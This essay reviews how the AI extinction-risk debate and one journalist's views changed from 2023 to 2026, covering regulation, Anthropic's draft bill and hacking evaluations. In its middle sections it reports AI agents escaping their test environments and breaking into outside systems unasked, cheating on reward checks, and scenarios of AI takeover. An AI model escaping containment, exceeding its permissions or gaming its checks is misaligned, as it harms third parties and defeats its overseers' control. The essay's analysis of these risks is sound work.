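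Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which had been before Congress since July. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators could certify themselves without needing a licence or meeting a standard. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

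Both bills would have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Anthropic's draft would also have kept state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. This was a strange proposal from Amodei's company, because he complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves at lightning pace while political institutions are as slow as Tolkien's Treebeard.

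The draft does not look like regulatory capture at the expense of smaller firms. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it included a $500 million revenue test and a computing-power threshold for models. These would have spared most start-ups if they worked like the similar tests in SB 53. Anthropic stood to gain protection from the government instead. Hashim thought this understandable because the Trump administration had already targeted the company, and he credited the draft with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

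Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a translation of proposals the company had already published. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The later position is much tougher, but the draft is probably better evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted, since the company did not expect the public to read it.

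### What Anthropic gave up

The evidence on whether Anthropic slowed down is mixed. The company invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

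Most of the progress METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so it isn't evidence that he broke a promise, though it does show how much slowing down was needed. Anthropic gave METR the data, which would have been unwise for a company interested only in appearances, but it redacted parts of the resulting report.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the field before using it for research on making later models more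 capable. The training delay is the clearest sacrifice in the record, though the company would have had commercial reasons to guard its weights anyway. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, and Amodei presented it as an experiment.

### Why they still build it

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest reply by an executive to Bender's question. Amodei expects enormous benefits, above all in medicine. He also thinks that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. He thinks the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers work, so a careful company at the front can make everyone safer by publishing its methods and pushing competitors to match its standards. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In March 2023, OpenAI staff gave EU officials a different reason, stressing "learning by operating",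 which means releasing models and correcting them as people use them.

The argument about competitors has some force. If one company stops and four continue, the danger may hardly change, and the company loses whatever influence it had. But all five can reason this way, and each new competitor adds to the pressure on the rest. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His evidence for the Race to the Top is largely that recruits told rival companies which safety practices had attracted them to Anthropic, and the rivals then took an interest. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a better example. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that its idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate".

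Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He doesn't specify what finding would make it stop, and the people deciding would be those whose fortunes depend on continuing. Bengio shares much of his fear but has drawn the opposite conclusion. An October 2026 interview with him ran under a headline saying that people who prioritise safety should leave the frontier companies.

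If competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, its executives can sincerely fear AI and keep building it without contradiction. But the company should then be eager for strict rules that bind everyone. OpenAI opposed such rules in California in 2024, and Anthropic drafted weak ones in 2026. Wong's suspicion fits OpenAI's record fairly well up to 2025. Anthropic seems to be motivated by both real concern and self-protection, since it has paid to act on its concern but has also lobbied to protect itself. Meta and Nvidia resisted regulation without using extinction warnings.

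### Motive and truth

Even proof that every executive signed the extinction statement for profit would not show that the danger is unreal. A motive changes how strong a warning is as evidence, which depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real, compared with if it were not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. A disinterested expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were not, so hearing the expert's warning should raise the estimate to about 47%. An executive who profits from sounding alarmed might warn 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise the estimate only to about 13%. If he would warn either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if he were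 more likely to warn when the danger was not serious than when it was.

Wong's argument about interests, if correct, is a reason to ignore the executives' signatures. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Hinton, who had left Google by the time he signed, or the professors with no company to promote. They could still be wrong, and academics have their own interests in reputation and grants. The argument is equally a reason to distrust reassurance from people who profit from building AI quickly, including Huang, whose company sells the chips.

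## AI's record since 2023 and Wong's later reporting

Wong's science-fiction claim was partly a prediction, so it can now be checked against three and a half years of AI development. He had called progress incremental, which Whittaker attributed to "just more data and parameters", and he had seen nothing on offer that would end civilisation. AI has since advanced far beyond its 2023 abilities, but it is much less clear what that implies about the end of civilisation.

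### Reasoning models

Whittaker's remark reasonably described how companies improved their models up to 2023. It became out of date on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced a "reasoning model", trained to work for a long time on difficult problems in science, mathematics and programming. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had their own. In *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, Wong (2026) credits these models with almost all of the AI boom since then.

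Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and the training makes whatever led to a success more likely. This suits problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a proof or software. Whittaker would still be right to say that a reasoning model is much the same kind of neural network as GPT-4. But reinforcement learning involves more than adding data and parameters, and large gains came without the new design she thought was missing.

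Some of the clearest measurements are of hacking. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, so the institute built harder ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, although it had stronger security and the institute had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

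GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

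Other tests from the same autumn show a large improvement on all but the hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

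The length of hacking tasks that models can complete is also growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes estimates from the AI Security Institute, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert and counts those that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of a little under threefold. Even if each new model is an incremental improvement on the last, as Wong said of GPT-4, the total improvement over three years can be enormous.

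### From misbehaviour to extinction

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their companies' test environments and broke into other organisations' systems without being asked to. Wong blames reinforcement learning, which he says trains models to reach a solution "by any means necessary". The explanation makes sense, because when a program checks only the answer, a model gets the same reward for cheating as for solving the problem.

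These incidents are better evidence of danger than results from a simulated network, because the systems were real and the companies did not notice until afterwards. They show that AI agents could get past some real defences, and that the companies could not reliably keep the agents within limits or always tell when they had crossed one. In 2023 a critic could reasonably have called that science fiction. The danger also doesn't depend on the machines being conscious, an idea that Wong's interviewees have often attacked.

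But an agent that can break into a company is still far less dangerous than one that can kill everybody. To kill everybody, an AI would need a lasting aim that conflicted with human survival and enough power in the physical world to pursue it, and people would have to fail to stop it. The incidents make a conflict of aims more plausible and are some evidence that people might be slow to react, but they are very little evidence about the other conditions.

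In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) focuses on the last step of the doom scenario, the extinction itself. Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, expects superintelligent machines to arrive eventually. Even if such a machine wanted to take over, he writes, someone must still explain how motive and intelligence together would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far, but he found its account of the extinction weak.

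This is a good objection to confident forecasts but a weaker one to worry. Someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. Marcus might answer that a chess player can't unplug the opponent, and that humans have a lot of experience fighting wars. The disagreement is then about how much intelligence can achieve against people who control the electricity and the weapons, which a hacking test can't settle.

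The published probabilities can't settle it either, because there is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three, with no date. Both men have thought hard about the subject, but their figures are judgements. Pinker is sceptical of such forecasts and wants to separate AI safety from AI doom. That distinction is useful here because the 2026 break-ins are strong evidence that AI safety is an urgent problem but only modest evidence for doom.

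### Wong's change of mind

Wong returned to the subject in *The Atlantic* on 21 August 2025 and 12 August 2026. His view changed considerably between 2023 and 2026, though some of his complaints stayed the same.

| | June 2023 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Only incremental | Faster since late 2024, perhaps reaching its limits | "Near-superhuman" at hacking |
| Danger from rogue AI | Science fiction | Concerns "harder to dismiss" | "Past time to start worrying" |
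| Executives' warnings | Advertising and lobbying | "Perversely excellent marketing" | "Both sincere and cynical" |
| Present harms | The main subject | A reason to listen to the doomers | Barely mentioned |
| Main complaint about the companies | They want to shape their own regulation | A few people control AI with little oversight | They build systems before they understand them |

In 2025 Wong became more sympathetic to the people he calls doomers, partly because of AI's present harms. Chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychotic episodes and had given others instructions for self-mutilation. Wong wrote that such products had already, "in a sense, gone rogue", even if they were no closer to ending the world. In 2023 he had treated talk of extinction as concealing present harms. Raji, whom he interviewed again, still rejected the idea of self-improving machines that become conscious,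 but she said that today's failures could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow".

Wong was still unconvinced by the technology. OpenAI's new GPT-5 could not reliably count the Bs in "blueberry", and he suggested that the advances of late 2024 might already be running out. Measurements from the following year strongly contradicted that suggestion. He took the doomers seriously mainly because he worried that a tiny number of people were shaping AI with "very little public input or oversight", a concern that does not depend on superintelligence being possible.

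Wong also comes closest to addressing the old dispute in the 2025 article. He wrote that in 2023 an "insurmountable chasm" separated people worried about present harms from people worried about future ones, and that talk of extinction "struck many as a convenient way to distract" from AI's existing problems. He thought the gap might now be shrinking. He didn't say that he had shared the view he attributed to "many", or that he had written one of the best-known articles on that side. Neither of the later articles mentions "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

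By August 2026 Wong had accepted that AI escaping its makers' control was a serious danger in its own right. The word "panic" in his article's headline overstates its argument, because the harms he describes are mostly fraud, sabotage, theft and misinformation. He calls the idea that groups of agents could effectively undermine human instructions "speculation", though far better grounded than six months earlier. Five days after publication he discussed the article on New York public radio, in WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue*. The segment's description has a similar tone, referring to "potentially dangerous mistakes" by some of the biggest companies.

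Wong remained suspicious of the companies. He warned that they have "almost total control of the narrative", and that a story about boundlessly powerful technology might appeal to investors when OpenAI sells shares to the public. Bender had made nearly the same point to him in 2023, and he used it then to dismiss the warning. In 2026 he noted the motive, asked outside experts about the evidence, and concluded that the danger was real. That is a much better way to treat a source with a stake in the story. He still blames the companies for recklessness, saying they have "barreled ahead" without knowing how to control what they build.

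Wong also relied on different sources. Bender, Whittaker, Raji, Noble and Cahn do not appear in the 2026 article, and most of the outside experts he quotes work for organisations concerned with dangerous AI, including Apollo Research, the Future of Life Institute and CAIS itself. They don't work for the AI companies, but they were as likely to be alarmed by the break-ins as his 2023 interviewees were to be annoyed by the statement. The 2026 article also omits the discrimination and labour abuses that the earlier one covered at length. One article can't cover everything, but the omission is a small example of what the critics predicted, because a reporter who had cared about biased software gave it less space once rogue AI became the story.

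The 2026 article discloses that OpenAI, the company Wong criticises most, has a content-licensing agreement with *The Atlantic*. There is no obvious sign that the agreement softened the article. The magazine's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, discussed what the deal had and had not delivered in the Channels with Peter Kafka episode *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*.

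### The dispute in autumn 2026

The argument came back in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. He thought Coxon's warning differed in how far it spread and in the political mood at the time. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, and within days the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

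Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a version of the distraction claim that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She argues that, whatever the executives believe, their warnings give them a "highly convenient" excuse for not addressing the damage AI already does. Her best evidence is the timing, since the warnings came just as people across American politics were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But they also came just after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. And if opposition to data centres was growing that summer, the frightening news had not yet distracted people from them. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, although Lennard could reply that the executives' campaign had only just begun.

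The other side has more trouble with the question of who counts as an expert. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make AI know best what it will do to the world. Marcus agrees that technical staff have no special knowledge of how the world works outside their field. Both are right that being good at training models doesn't make someone good at predicting what will happen to a civilisation. But Ball goes too far when he says the extinction story was "imposed by the AI industry itself", because his own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

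Marcus accepts that many people inside the companies are sincere, which Wong's 2023 article only partly conceded. But he thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all. That would be a terrible irony for people trying to prevent a catastrophe. He doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, however, and the companies' products are the simpler explanation.

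On the other side, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because someone who sees one can assume there are more. His best argument is that the evidence now consists of events rather than predictions, since the companies had admitted to several break-ins, some of them only after outsiders had found them. Futrelle grants that the agents were not superhuman. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the largest incident. She was not sure there would be another warning as clear "before it's too late".

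The historian Rutger Bregman agreed for years with the people who called AI a con. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he changed sides because the sceptics kept being wrong about what AI would be able to do, while the people with the strange warnings kept being right. A good record is a reason to listen to someone's next forecast, but a weaker one when that forecast is of a different kind. Someone who correctly predicted that models would learn to hack may still be wrong about whether they will exterminate us.

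Even so, people on both sides increasingly want the same things done. Futrelle concludes, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively", and the call for regulation would suit Lennard's readers as well as Coxon's. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* rejects the central fear but still blames a small group of companies for the "eccentric way" they pursue AI. By 2025, according to Wong, organisations worried about the apocalypse had also begun working on automation, privacy and deepfakes.

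Two of the remedies Wong recommended in 2023, public documentation and legal liability, would now serve both causes. Documentation can help outsiders find a system that is biased or one that cheats on its tests. A court could make a company pay if its agent breaks into a computer system or its chatbot libels someone. Limits on new data centres would please neighbours worried about water and slow the training of more powerful models.

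The agreement is only partial. A rule that covers only the most advanced models would not stop a cheap, old program from rejecting job applicants because of their race. Nor would better enforcement of civil-rights law keep an AI agent inside its test environment. A regulator with a small staff would still have to choose which problem to work on first.
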